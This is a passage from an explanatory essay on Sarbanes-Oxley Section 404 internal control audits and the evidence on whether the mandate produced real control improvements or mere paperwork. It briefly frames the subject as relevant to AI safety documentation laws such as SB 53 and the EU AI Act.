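# Sarbanes-Oxley internal control mandates: the evidence on substantive and box-ticking compliance, and what it suggests for AI safety documentation laws

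## What Section 404 requires and how a control is tested

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US securities law, requires public companies to report on their internal controls, which are the approvals, reconciliations, access limits and other procedures meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are accurate. Every year management must assess whether those controls work and publish its conclusion. Larger companies must also pay their outside auditor to examine the controls and give an opinion on them. People have complained about the provision for two decades, and researchers have studied it extensively. Most of the argument is about whether companies that have to document their controls behave differently or only produce more documents. The same question now applies to AI laws. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, and the EU AI Act require developers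 of the most capable AI models to document how they assess and limit severe risks, but both laws are too new for there to be evidence of their effects.

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after a series of accounting scandals. Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in outside entities that its own executives had set up, and went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, announced on June 25, 2002 that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion over five quarters, mainly by booking ordinary running costs as long-term investments. Arthur Andersen had audited and approved both companies' accounts. The House then passed the Act by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it five weeks after the WorldCom announcement.

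Both companies already had a legal duty to keep adequate controls. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, better known for banning bribes to foreign officials, required every US-traded company to keep accurate books and to have controls that gave reasonable assurance that managers had authorized each transaction and staff had recorded it properly. But the law gave outsiders no way to learn whether a company complied. Auditors did study controls to decide how far they could trust a client's figures. If an auditor found the controls poor, however, he or she simply tested more transactions, or "audited around" the flaw, in the words of *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, published in 2006 by the PCAOB, the board that now oversees US auditors. The year-end accounts could pass the audit with the flaw still in place, and investors continued to rely on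 unaudited quarterly figures.

### What the Act added

Section 404(a) requires each annual report to state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting, and to "contain an assessment, as of the end of the most recent fiscal year," of whether those controls are effective. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted the rules implementing this requirement on May 27, 2003, according to FindLaw's *Securities and Exchange Commission Requires Internal Control Report for Annual Reports*. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the accounts to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment as part of the same engagement, a duty known as auditor attestation.

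Section 302 works alongside it. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify, every quarter and every year, that the company's filings contain no material misstatement, that they have evaluated the controls, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weakness. ("Material" means large or telling enough to matter to a reasonable investor.)

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. Before 2002 auditors answered to state licensing bodies and to a part-time board that the audit firms dominated. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, writes the standards they must follow, inspects their work and disciplines them. Fees on companies and auditors fund it, rather than money from Congress. Congress left the details of the control audit to the PCAOB, so much of what companies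 experienced as "Section 404" is in the auditing standards rather than the statute.

Management needs criteria for judging whether controls are effective, and the SEC lets it choose any framework that a body of experts developed through a proper public process. The usual choice in the United States is the framework published in the early 1990s by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body. It divides internal control into five components: the control environment (which includes the ethical "tone at the top"), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The approvals and reconciliations that fill most Section 404 files all belong to one component, control activities.

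None of these rules lists the controls a company must have, as Coates and Srinivasan (2014) stress in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies. The Act left the 1977 requirement unchanged, and a company may run any control system that it believes meets that requirement, even one in which its auditor sees significant weaknesses. Section 404 forced companies to disclose the weaknesses. Congress relied on investors and the courts to get them fixed, on the theory that managers would spend money on repairs if they feared that shareholders might sell or sue. Coates and Srinivasan note that no one knew in 2002 whether companies would pay whatever it took to avoid a bad report or would live with their weaknesses and the market's reaction.

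This mechanism can fail in two ways. Investors may not care about the disclosure, which leaves managers little reason to act. Managers may also want a good report but find it easier to get one by improving the paperwork than by improving the control. How easily they can do that depends on what auditors check.

### One control, from risk to verdict

In this example, a manufacturer requires its finance director to approve any supplier payment above $50,000 before the money leaves the bank. The company and its figures are invented, but the steps follow a payments example in an appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the original standard for control audits, and the current PCAOB rules in *AS 2201* (2007).

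The auditor starts from the accounts and asks what could go wrong. A clerk could pay a forged invoice, pay for steel that never arrived, or pay the same bill twice. Any of these would cause errors in the company's records of its cash and its debts to suppliers. Auditors link each risk to particular "assertions," such as that the recorded cash exists and that the list of debts is complete.

The manufacturer next writes down the control, which reads roughly as follows. A clerk matches each invoice to the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. For invoices above $50,000, the finance director reviews the three documents and signs a cover sheet. A different employee, who cannot enter invoices or add suppliers, then releases the payment. Under the 2004 standard, whose full text is in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), auditors looked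 for a description like this for every relevant assertion in every significant account, along with the results of management's own tests. If the description was inadequate, the auditor had to treat the gap as a deficiency in its own right and could rate it a material weakness. The pressure to document controls came from this standard, since the text of Section 404 never mentions documenting them.

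The auditor then performs a walkthrough, following one payment, say $82,000 for steel, from the purchase order to the ledger with the same screens and papers the staff use. Along the way, the auditor asks staff what they do when they find an error, what errors they have found, and whether anyone has asked them to skip the step. If a finance director has never found anything wrong in an invoice pack, then under the SEC notice the auditor should work out whether the earlier checks are very good or the director lacks the skill to spot a mistake.

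Testing the design means checking whether the control would stop the error if a competent person performed it as written. Here a buyer could get around the control by splitting a $90,000 order into two of $45,000. If nothing else catches split orders, the design is deficient, even if every required signature is on file. Suppose, though, that the purchasing software flags repeat orders to the same supplier, so the design passes.

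The auditor then tests whether people follow the procedure. In the PCAOB example, the auditor picks 25 payments made between January and September and looks for the clerk's initials on each. Because a signature "does not necessarily mean that the person carefully reviewed it before signing," the auditor also redoes the check, comparing the items on each invoice with the order and the delivery record and adding up the figures again. The PCAOB ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking, watching, inspecting documents, and redoing the work. Asking alone is never enough. Because the sample ends in September, the auditor returns near year-end, asks whether anything has changed, and follows one December payment through the process.

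If the 25 payments are treated as a random sample and the finance director skips 5% of approvals, the chance that all 25 come up clean is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%. A clean sample of this size supports roughly 90% confidence that the true failure rate is below 9%. That is decent evidence that the routine works, but poor evidence that no bad payment slipped through. Software is much easier to test. In a companion example, the computer does the matching, and the auditor tries to break it by recording a delivery with no purchase order, submitting a duplicate invoice, and entering a price outside the permitted tolerance. One attempt at each is enough, because a program handles every case the same way as long as no one can tamper with it.

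Suppose one of the 25 payments fails the test. A payment of $180,000 went out unsigned on a Friday because the finance director was on leave, and the director signed the sheet on Monday. One lapse does not automatically make the control ineffective, since the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. But the auditor cannot dismiss the lapse based on the clerk's explanation. The North Carolina State Treasurer's *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses*, guidance for government audits, explains that if the auditor chose the sample size expecting no failures, one failure means the test has not provided the intended confidence. In the arithmetic above, the 9% ceiling rises to about 15%. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor looks for the cause and tests more payments, and a second failure is enough to find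 the control ineffective. Here, the auditor finds a second unsigned payment, also from a week when the director was away, and learns that the company never named a deputy. The auditor concludes that the control is ineffective and will now check more of the year's payments directly.

### How auditors grade the failure

A failed control is a *deficiency*, meaning that staff doing their normal work could not rely on it to prevent or catch an error in time. The fault can be in the control's design, as with the split orders, or in its operation, as with the missing signatures. A *material weakness* is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or detected. A *significant deficiency* is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's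 reporting.

The grade depends on how likely an error is and how large it could be. It does not depend on whether an error has happened. Both unsigned payments may have bought real steel at the agreed price, and the grade would be the same. Much turns instead on whether some other control would have caught the mistake. Another appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* shows this with a company whose policy calls for monthly reconciliation of accounts between its business units, and whose staff do not get it done on time. Where the individual transfers are small and managers investigate large differences every month, the failing is a significant deficiency. Where the transfers are often material and nobody investigates the differences, the same failing is a material weakness. Applied to the manufacturer, the reasoning runs like this:

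| Grade | What else is in place at the manufacturer | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The employee who releases the money independently checks every large payment against the delivery record | Management |
| Significant deficiency | The only backstop is a monthly spending review, sharp enough to catch a material error but not a smaller one | The audit committee, in writing |
| Material weakness | There is no backstop, and single payments are often material | Everyone: management must report its controls as ineffective, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion |

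Several significant deficiencies may together amount to a material weakness. For example, the manufacturer would have three affecting the same accounts if it also reconciled its supplier accounts late and gave too many people access to the payment system.

As the last column shows, investors are told about a material weakness but ordinarily not about anything less severe. Disclosure therefore depends on a judgment about the likelihood and size of a possible misstatement, for which the PCAOB sets no numerical threshold. Reasonable auditors can differ, and management has an incentive to argue for the less severe grade. The Center for Audit Quality (2018), which represents US audit firms, wrote a training case on this kind of decision, in which a control over prepaid insurance misses an error and the audit team concludes that the failure is neither a material weakness nor a significant deficiency.

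Management can also avoid reporting a weakness legitimately, by fixing it before the fiscal year ends, because the opinion covers controls as of the last day of that year. If the manufacturer names a deputy in August and the new arrangement runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the company can report effective controls in December, and readers of the annual report may never learn about the problem. A clean report can therefore mean that the pressure led management to fix a problem before it had to disclose it.

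### How the rules have changed

Auditing Standard No. 2 required auditors to perform at least one walkthrough themselves for every major class of transactions. Their own work had to supply the principal evidence for their opinion, and they had to evaluate both the controls and management's process for assessing them. Complaints followed quickly. *SEC Approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007), in the trade magazine Treasury & Risk, described the early years as a costly documentation "free-for-all."

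Auditing Standard No. 5, which the PCAOB has since renumbered AS 2201, bases the audit on risk. The auditor starts with the financial statements, works down to the areas where a material error is realistically possible, and concentrates testing there. The standard recommends walkthroughs but no longer sets a quota for them. Auditors may rely more on the work of a company's internal auditors and on what they learned in earlier years, and at smaller companies they may accept less formal paperwork. Auditors no longer give a separate opinion on management's process. According to Compliance Week, the SEC's deputy chief accountant, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, said this change addressed a concern that outside auditors had been driving management's own evaluation.

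Suppose the manufacturer's controller reviews all large payments each month, closely enough to catch any material mistake. Under the 2007 standard, the auditor can test that review instead of the individual signatures, whereas tests of such company-level controls were never sufficient by themselves under the 2004 standard.

The threshold for a material weakness stayed nearly the same when the PCAOB reworded it in 2007. The 2004 definition required a "more than remote" likelihood of material error and the 2007 definition requires a "reasonable possibility," but the PCAOB tied both phrases to the same two terms in an older accounting rule, "reasonably possible" and "probable." Auditors did get more freedom in how they look for material weaknesses.

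Who must have the audit has changed more often. The main test is public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders.

- **2004:** The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2 in March. US companies with a public float above $75 million had to comply for fiscal years ending after November 15.
- **2007:** The SEC approved Auditing Standard No. 5 on July 25, for fiscal years ending on or after November 15.
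- **2010:** After several postponements for companies with less than $75 million in public float, Congress exempted them from attestation permanently in the Dodd-Frank Act.
- **2012:** In the JOBS Act, Congress gave newly listed companies, except the largest, up to five years before attestation applies.
- **2020:** The SEC exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million, provided that their public float is below $700 million.

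A 2026 proposal would narrow the attestation duty again. All of these exemptions apply only to Section 404(b), so an exempt company's management must still assess its controls and report on them under Section 404(a), and its officers must still sign certifications under Section 302.

### Telling substantive compliance from box-ticking

*Substantive compliance* changes what a company does, so that failures become rarer or come to light earlier. *Box-ticking compliance* produces the records a rule requires without such a change. For example, two finance directors might each have 400 signed cover sheets on file. One reads every invoice pack and sends some back, while the other signs the week's pile on Friday afternoon without reading it. Counting the sheets, or the hours and fees that went into them, would not show the difference. An auditor could find it by redoing the checks; otherwise it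 might emerge only after a bad payment.

Researchers who study thousands of companies cannot redo the checks, so they look at what happens to the accounts. If compliance is mostly substantive, companies under the mandate should have less fraud and fewer restatements (corrections of published accounts) than similar companies outside it, and they should tend to report weak controls before errors result. If compliance is mostly box-ticking, paperwork and fees will grow while errors stay as common as before, and companies will keep reporting effective controls until they have to restate their accounts. The size thresholds create a natural experiment, in which a rule happens to treat similar companies differently. A company with $70 million in public float resembles one with $80 million in most respects except the attestation duty.

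A fall in the number of reported material weaknesses could mean that controls have improved or that auditors have stopped looking hard. A rise in restatements could mean worse accounting or better controls that uncover old mistakes. Because the PCAOB lists the restatement of a material error among the indicators of a material weakness, many companies will report a weakness just after they correct their accounts. A study that counts those reports as advance warnings will overstate the mandate's benefits. Comparing companies on either side of the thresholds isolates the effect of the outside audit but leaves open what Section 404(a) achieves, because both groups must still provide a management report and signed certifications.

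## The case that the mandate improved real control

Defenders of Section 404 point out that many companies had neglected their controls before 2002. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2007 that Sarbanes-Oxley "created new incentives for firms to spend money on internal controls" that a 1977 law already required. A 2009 SEC staff study of Section 404 called such spending "deferred maintenance." If that is right, part of the early spending went to fixing controls that companies should have fixed years before, and the mandate deserves credit for any improvement that resulted.

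James Doty, then chairman of the PCAOB, made a similar claim in a 2016 speech. He said the board's inspectors had seen auditors make companies improve their controls, and he called those auditors "the unsung heroes who avert the scandals that don't happen." He added that inspectors had also found numerous audit reports that audit firms should not have issued. EY, one of the largest audit firms, quoted the speech in its 2017 defense of the law, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act at 15*. EY sells control audits and Doty's board oversaw them, so both had reason to think well of them.

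Investors have less at stake in the audit business, and those regulators have asked mostly agree that the mandate helped. For the 2009 study, SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, securities analysts, credit raters and other users of financial statements. They generally thought having to disclose weaknesses made managers fix them sooner, though they disagreed about how much a reported weakness affected their own decisions. In a 2010 Center for Audit Quality poll of 1,001 investors, 65% were concerned about permanently exempting small companies from Section 404.

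Researchers cannot count the scandals that the mandate prevented, so they have examined the steps by which it should work: tests find a weakness, disclosing it costs the company money, managers fix it, and the accounts improve.

### From a failed test to a repair

Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, examined the material weaknesses that 261 companies disclosed. Most came from spending too little on accounting controls. Typical failings were poor rules for deciding when to record revenue, one person holding duties that two should share, disorderly closing of the books, and poorly reconciled accounts. The accounts most often affected included inventory and customers' unpaid bills. A better-written manual would fix few of these problems, which supports the defenders' claim that the tests found real faults.

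The number of control faults found also depends on how hard auditors look. Audit firms had reason to take more care once PCAOB inspectors began checking whether they had enough evidence for their control opinions, because bad inspection results hurt auditors' pay and promotion. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions, and that these opinions were warranted.

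Disclosing a weakness then has to be costly for the company. Share prices fell by about 0.95% on average when companies revealed a material weakness, according to a 2007 study by Hammersley and colleagues that Coates and Srinivasan summarize. The larger effect may be on the cost of equity, the yearly return investors demand for holding a company's shares. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk* (2009), estimated that it rose by 0.93 of a percentage point around the first disclosure of a control deficiency. For a company whose shares are worth $500 million, that is about $4.7 million a year in extra return. The company bears this cost through a lower share price, not a direct payment, and so raises less money from any new shares it sells.

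The same team found that the cost of equity fell by 151 basis points at companies that repaired their deficiencies, and by 116 basis points at companies that looked likely to report a problem but then received a clean opinion from their auditor. Investors had apparently already suspected the second group, and the opinion reassured them. Lenders also charged companies with weak controls more, and wrote loan contracts that relied less on the borrower's accounts and more on collateral and credit ratings.

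These penalties were enough to get most companies, but far from all, to fix their weaknesses. Johnstone and colleagues (2011) followed 733 US companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006. By the end of the first year, 59% had repaired it. After three years, 30% were still disclosing the same weakness. Companies that made repairs often also changed managers and directors and hired a better-qualified chief financial officer. In *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality*, Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues (2012) tracked repair rates by type and found that some kinds of weakness are harder to fix than others.

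Companies can be slow to repair their controls. In late 2024, an independent committee recommended that Super Micro, which makes servers for AI, appoint a new chief financial officer. CFO Dive reported in 2026 that the company had not yet done so, and one observer told the publication that repair of its controls would "linger and languish" until someone strong took charge.

A company can also announce a repair that does not last. Andrew Imdieke ran internal audit at the bookseller Borders before he became an accounting professor, and he noticed companies that reported a weakness in inventory, said they had fixed it, and a year later corrected their accounts because of the same problem. He grew skeptical about "the extent to which other companies were really fixing these problems," he said in Mendoza College of Business' *Time is on management's side, study shows*. His doctoral research, *Failed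 Remediation of Material Weaknesses* (Imdieke 2016), counted a repair as failed if the company later restated its accounts for the year in which it claimed success, and found that 18.5% of repairs failed. If the same rate applied to the companies that Johnstone and colleagues followed, slightly under half of them would have made a lasting repair within a year. The true share could be lower, because the test misses failed repairs that never lead to a restatement.

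### Whether repaired controls produce better accounts

Researchers test the last step by looking at accruals, the accounting entries that record a sale or a cost when it happens rather than when cash changes hands. Suppose the manufacturer from the payments example ships $100,000 of parts in December and gives the customer 60 days to pay. It records the sale at once and sets aside $3,000 for possible nonpayment, so its books show $97,000 to come. In February the customer pays only $80,000 because the warehouse sent too few parts. The December figure was wrong by $17,000, and a working check of shipments against invoices would have caught the mistake.

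Outsiders cannot see individual errors like this one, but they can see how well a company's accruals match its cash over time. The usual method fits an equation of this form:

A(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t) + b₃C(t+1) + e(t)

Here A(t) is the company's short-term accruals in year t, and the three C terms are its operating cash flows in the previous, current and following years. The remainder, e(t), is the part of the accruals that these cash flows don't explain. If it swings widely from year to year, the accruals are noisy and a poor guide to cash. A related measure, abnormal accruals, is the gap between a company's accruals and the level expected from features such as its sales growth and the amount of equipment it has.

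Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2006), who also studied the cost of equity, used both measures in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation*. Companies that reported control deficiencies had noisier accruals than companies that did not. When an auditor confirmed that a company had repaired its deficiencies, its accruals improved relative to those of companies that had not repaired theirs. The auditor's confirmation matters because many announced repairs do not fix the problem. Among companies whose auditors gave different control opinions in successive years, accrual quality moved in the same direction as the opinion.

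Companies with weak controls had unusually large abnormal accruals in both directions, which means their errors understated profit as well as overstating it. Managers who falsify accounts to please investors mostly overstate profit, so this pattern points to honest mistakes. Better controls over routine work can reduce such mistakes without doing much to stop executives who order false entries. Defenders of the mandate therefore need separate evidence to show that fraud fell too.

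### Effects beyond the accounts

Managers run a business using many of the same figures that go into its published accounts, so weak controls that corrupt those figures should lead to bad decisions as well as bad reports. Cheng, Goh and Kim (2018) describe how in *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*. A company that forecasts too many sales from faulty records makes too much, then pays to store goods that go out of date. If it forecasts too few, it buys materials at the last minute and pays for overtime. If it misstates its expenses, it miscalculates what each product costs and sets the wrong price. Consistent with this account, Feng, Li and McVay (2009) found that companies with ineffective controls gave investors less accurate forecasts of their own results, presumably because managers were working from bad numbers.

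*Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting affect a Firm's Operations?* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared companies that had material weaknesses in tracking inventory with companies whose controls were effective. The main measure was inventory turnover, the cost of the goods a company sells in a year divided by the value of the stock it holds. Companies with inventory weaknesses had lower turnover and more often had to write down stock that had lost value. At companies that repaired the weakness, turnover, sales, gross profit and operating cash flow all rose.

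The rise in inventory turnover after companies repaired their controls is one of the more useful findings on Section 404 for distinguishing substantive compliance from box-ticking. A company can collect signed stock counts without selling its goods any faster, so turnover should not have changed if the repairs had improved only the paperwork.

Cheng and colleagues studied whole companies instead of warehouses. They scored companies large enough to need auditor attestation, from 2004 to 2013, by how much output each got from its inputs compared with the best performers. Companies with material weaknesses scored lower, and their scores rose after they fixed the weaknesses. The gap was wider when the weakness involved computer systems or a shortage of qualified staff, since either can corrupt many figures at once, and when it affected central accounts such as sales. The researchers also found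 some evidence that smaller companies gained more from good controls, which matters because compliance costs them more for their size. Other researchers found that fixing weaknesses led to better investment decisions, and that companies with weak controls over tax accounting paid tax at higher rates.

### Whether repair or recovery explains the gains

A company that repairs its controls often changes in other ways at the same time. Suppose the manufacturer loses customers, cuts its accounting staff, loses track of its stock and reports a material weakness. Two years later, orders recover. The company can now afford a new finance director, who repairs the controls, and its stock sells faster because customers have returned. Accruals and inventory turnover improve alongside the controls, but the returning customers cause much of the improvement. This is plausible because Ge and McVay found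 that weaknesses usually reflect a shortage of resources, and Feng and colleagues found that sales rose after repairs.

The repair studies only partly answer this objection. Skaife and colleagues compared companies that repaired their controls with companies that reported problems and did not repair them. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that every troubled company improves with time, but the companies that made repairs may have been the ones whose business was recovering. Feng and colleagues found a more specific link, between weak inventory controls and trouble with inventory. But Cheng and colleagues, who used a broader measure, found no statistically significant link between inventory weaknesses and a company's efficiency, though they did find one for other weaknesses. Repairing either kind was associated with a gain in efficiency.

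An earlier version of the efficiency study, Kim and Goh's *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*, also provides suggestive evidence from timing. It found that companies were already inefficient in the years before they disclosed a weakness and caught up after repairing it. Bad publicity from the disclosure therefore could not have caused the inefficiency, but a temporary business slump could produce the same pattern.

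Better evidence comes from rules that applied to companies whether or not they were recovering. Coates and Srinivasan describe two studies of such rules. Altamuro and Beatty (2010) examined banks, which had to start reporting on their internal controls under rules adopted in 1992. After the change, the amounts banks set aside for bad loans more closely tracked the loans they later wrote off. Arping and Sautner (2013) studied European companies with US share listings, which had to comply with Section 404 only after 2006. After that year, but not before, analysts' forecasts for these companies became more accurate, and agreed more with one another, than forecasts for similar foreign companies without a US listing. Neither study follows individual repairs, but both found better financial information where a control-reporting rule took effect. A chance recovery in business is a much less likely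 explanation for these results.

It is uncertain how many repairs companies would have made without a law, though some would have found and fixed their problems anyway, particularly after Enron had frightened boards and lenders. But studies of disclosed weaknesses miss every repair that managers made before year-end to avoid disclosure. The share of companies receiving an adverse opinion fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010, although less demanding audits may explain part of that. Coates and Srinivasan judged the evidence on causes to be weak across the Act as a whole. Chalmers, Hay and Khlif (2018) were more positive in *Internal Control in Accounting Research*, a review of 94 papers, mostly from later years. They thought the disclosures worthwhile on the whole, but could not say whether the benefits exceeded the cost.

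### What people who do the work report

The people who run controls know things that researchers cannot get from published accounts. Rittenberg and Miller (2005), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work*, surveyed 171 heads of internal audit and audit managers in the autumn of 2004, when most companies had finished their first evaluation but outside auditors had not finished testing. Respondents described more active boards, a more orderly year-end close, set procedures for following up suspected fraud, and closer attention to computer controls. They also reported bringing back basic controls, such as reconciling accounts and splitting duties between employees, that had lapsed as companies cut staff or merged departments.

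The respondents had an interest in reporting improvements, because Section 404 made internal auditors more important. Their professional body published the survey, and Miller was a partner at Deloitte, which sold compliance work. Almost 70% of the companies had sales above $1 billion, so the results are weak evidence about small ones. The list of improvements also includes better documentation of controls, which critics would count as paperwork.

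Finance executives make more convincing witnesses for the defense, since they bear the cost and many of them disliked the law. The SEC surveyed them in December 2008 and January 2009 and heard from about 2,900 companies, a response rate of about 35%, when earlier surveys on Section 404 had typically managed 5%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, ran a smaller survey for GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). It approached 746 companies and 25% replied. The SEC asked about Section 404 in general and the GAO about the outside audit in particular, yet the shares of companies reporting a benefit are close:

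| Reported benefit | SEC, 2008–09 | GAO, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Better internal controls | 73% | 80% |
| Better financial reporting | 49% | 53% |
| Better prevention and detection of fraud | 48% | 46% |
| More confidence in other companies' reports | 40% | 52% |
| More investor confidence in the company | 27% | 30% |
| Easier to raise capital | Most saw no effect | 16% |

Executives were much less sure that the benefits were worth the money. In an optional part of the SEC survey, 19% saw a net benefit for the last full year and 20% thought costs and benefits balanced, leaving about three in five who saw a net cost. Opinion was becoming more favorable, however. For the year still in progress, 26% expected a net benefit and another 20% expected costs and benefits to balance. In 2012, the consultancy Protiviti, which sells compliance services, found that half of the public companies it surveyed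 thought the benefits at least matched the costs. Legal scholar Donald Langevoort speculated in 2007 that market and other incentives would soften managers' hostility to the Act, and Coates and Srinivasan think the surveys support him.

Companies that answer a survey may differ from those that ignore it. SEC staff checked for this by pressing a random sample of companies to reply, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the volunteers. Nonresponse could distort the GAO figures more. In the extreme case where none of the companies that didn't respond saw any benefit, the 80% figure for improved controls would fall to 20%. SEC staff also compared the audit fees that executives reported with official filings and found that they roughly agreed, but executives' opinions that controls improved can't be checked this way. Those opinions could be biased in either direction, since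 an executive who resents the cost may play down the benefits, while one who spent millions on new controls may be reluctant to call them useless.

Most executives also saw no effect on their ability to raise capital, whereas share-price research by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that investors charged companies noticeably more for it after a bad control report. These findings can both be true, because most companies never received a bad report and so faced no penalty. The first two rows of the table are harder to reconcile. At least a third of the companies that told the GAO the outside audit had improved their controls did not think it had improved their financial reporting. Their accounts may have been sound to begin with, or the better controls may have been largely better records.

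## The case that the mandate mainly produces paperwork

Critics of Section 404 agree that companies now keep much better records of their controls but doubt that the records have made the accounts more accurate. In June 2025, Lawrence Cunningham told a House subcommittee that companies had come to design controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness" (*Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*). Cunningham directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware and has sat on public company boards. He was testifying in favor of a bill that would exempt more low-revenue companies from auditor attestation.

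Cunningham argues in part that sound controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts. The manufacturer's approval control failed, yet its accounts may have been correct. A competitor with every signature on file could still overstate the value of its unsold stock. Consistent with this, audit standards promise only "reasonable assurance." But controls can still make errors rarer, just as locks make burglary rarer without being necessary or sufficient to prevent it. The useful question is how often errors occur with and without good controls, and companies with weak controls do have noisier accruals. Cunningham cites some of the same research, and even thinks the Act's greatest success may have been in curbing earnings management, the bending of accounting policies to reach a desired profit.

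Cunningham's claim about design is more serious, and he has been making it since 2004. An auditor can test only certain kinds of control. When lawmakers distrust managers, they require more auditing, so companies add controls that auditors can test. These may restrain managers less than controls that auditors can't test. Cunningham called this a paradox in which "the more controls there are, the less actual control exists." His example is a university proposal to make academics with research grants fill in time sheets. An auditor could easily verify the sheets, but they would have pushed academics toward reading and away from writing and teaching. Even accurate sheets would not have measured the value of the research.

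### Why companies build controls for the auditor

Cunningham draws on Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, whose 1997 book *The Audit Society* described auditing as a ritual. Auditing had spread from company accounts to organizations such as hospitals and universities. Auditors there could not judge a surgeon's work or a lecture, so they checked whether the organization had a system for monitoring quality. Organizations built these systems and kept the accompanying records in order to pass. The audits then reassured the public whether or not they had revealed much about the quality of the work.

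Power described two ways this goes wrong. In "decoupling," staff keep the paperwork separate from the real work. For example, a finance director signs the week's pile of cover sheets unread. In "colonization," the audit changes the work itself. A director who used to phone unfamiliar suppliers might stop, because phone calls leave nothing in the file. Critics complained that the book did not explain how such effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds by modeling the audit trail as a "formative process," in which making the record changes the work it covers.

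The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a similar conclusion by studying employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Over time, Edelman argued, judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers' idea of compliance became part of the law.

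In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec gives examples of such rulings and extends the argument to corporate crime. In 1999 the Supreme Court decided that employers who make good-faith efforts to obey discrimination law can escape punitive damages for what their managers do. According to Krawiec, a federal court in Maryland later found good faith in an employer that had "published, maintained, and distributed" its policies, although many other courts have found such policies inadequate. Similarly, under federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991, a company convicted of a crime can cut its fine by up to 60% if it had an "effective" compliance program.

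Judges cannot easily tell an effective program from an imitation. Krawiec argues that a company that profits from misconduct can therefore protect itself with a program that changes nothing, and that honest companies have to pay for the same program because lacking one will look bad if an employee ever breaks the law. She reviewed the research on the programs that the guidelines recommend and found no link between having such a program and less misconduct.

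Krawiec's evidence applies only partly to Section 404. The programs she studied consist largely of ethics codes, training and reporting lines, and often no outsider examines them until the company is in trouble. Auditor attestation makes compliance harder to imitate because an outsider examines the company's controls every year. The many companies exempt from attestation are closer to the ones she described. She also wrote before any company had filed a Section 404 report.

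### Records in place of judgment

Critics make three claims: that records replace judgment, that testing takes time auditors need for harder questions, and that routine controls cannot stop senior managers. These claims are easy to confuse, but each predicts a different pattern of errors.

Suppose before 2004 the manufacturer's finance director looked through the week's large invoices, passed most of them at a glance, and spent an hour on any that seemed odd. This might well catch a forged invoice, but an auditor could not test it because the director wrote nothing down. To give the auditor something to test, the company now has the director compare three documents and sign a sheet for each of 400 payments a year. At five minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, and an odd invoice gets the same five minutes as the rest. If this is typical, the mandate should increase paperwork without reducing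 the errors that only a suspicious reader would notice.

Vo (2007), in *Lifting the Curse of the SOX Through Employee Assessments*, describes this paperwork from experience. Before teaching law, Thuy-Nga Vo was director of finance at a Fortune 500 company and sat on its Sarbanes-Oxley compliance committee. A company might document seven procedures just for paying an invoice, from requesting the order to recording the payment. Staff also documented procedures for inventory, freight, payroll and every other activity that affected the accounts, and tested them all periodically. Some auditors wanted companies to account for who had attended meetings and who held keys to the offices. In one case, auditors identified more than 60,000 controls for management to document and test. In a Deloitte poll that Vo cites, 62% of participants said they had too many controls over routine areas.

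These details are good evidence of excess in the first years of the mandate, but weaker evidence that judgment suffered, because nobody measured how carefully finance directors read invoices before 2004. Auditors also redo checks to catch approvals that were signed without thought, though a sample of 25 payments out of 400 leaves 375 unexamined.

### Less time for hard accounting questions

Suppose that in November the manufacturer also signs a $3 million contract to supply parts and maintain the customer's equipment for three years. This year's revenue from the contract depends on how the company divides the price between parts and maintenance. Two splits look defensible, one giving $2.4 million and the other $1.5 million. The $900,000 difference is five times the unsigned $180,000 payment. Choosing between them takes an experienced auditor who understands both the contract and the accounting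 rules, but in January that auditor may be busy investigating the missing signature on the payment's cover sheet.

Cunningham told Congress that audit teams sometimes spent less time on complex accounting judgments because their firms had to document and test controls exhaustively. He said PCAOB inspections made this worse, since partners had to answer questions about last year's control work while they were trying to finish this year's audit. He attributed the observation to "practitioners," but named none and gave no figures for the hours involved.

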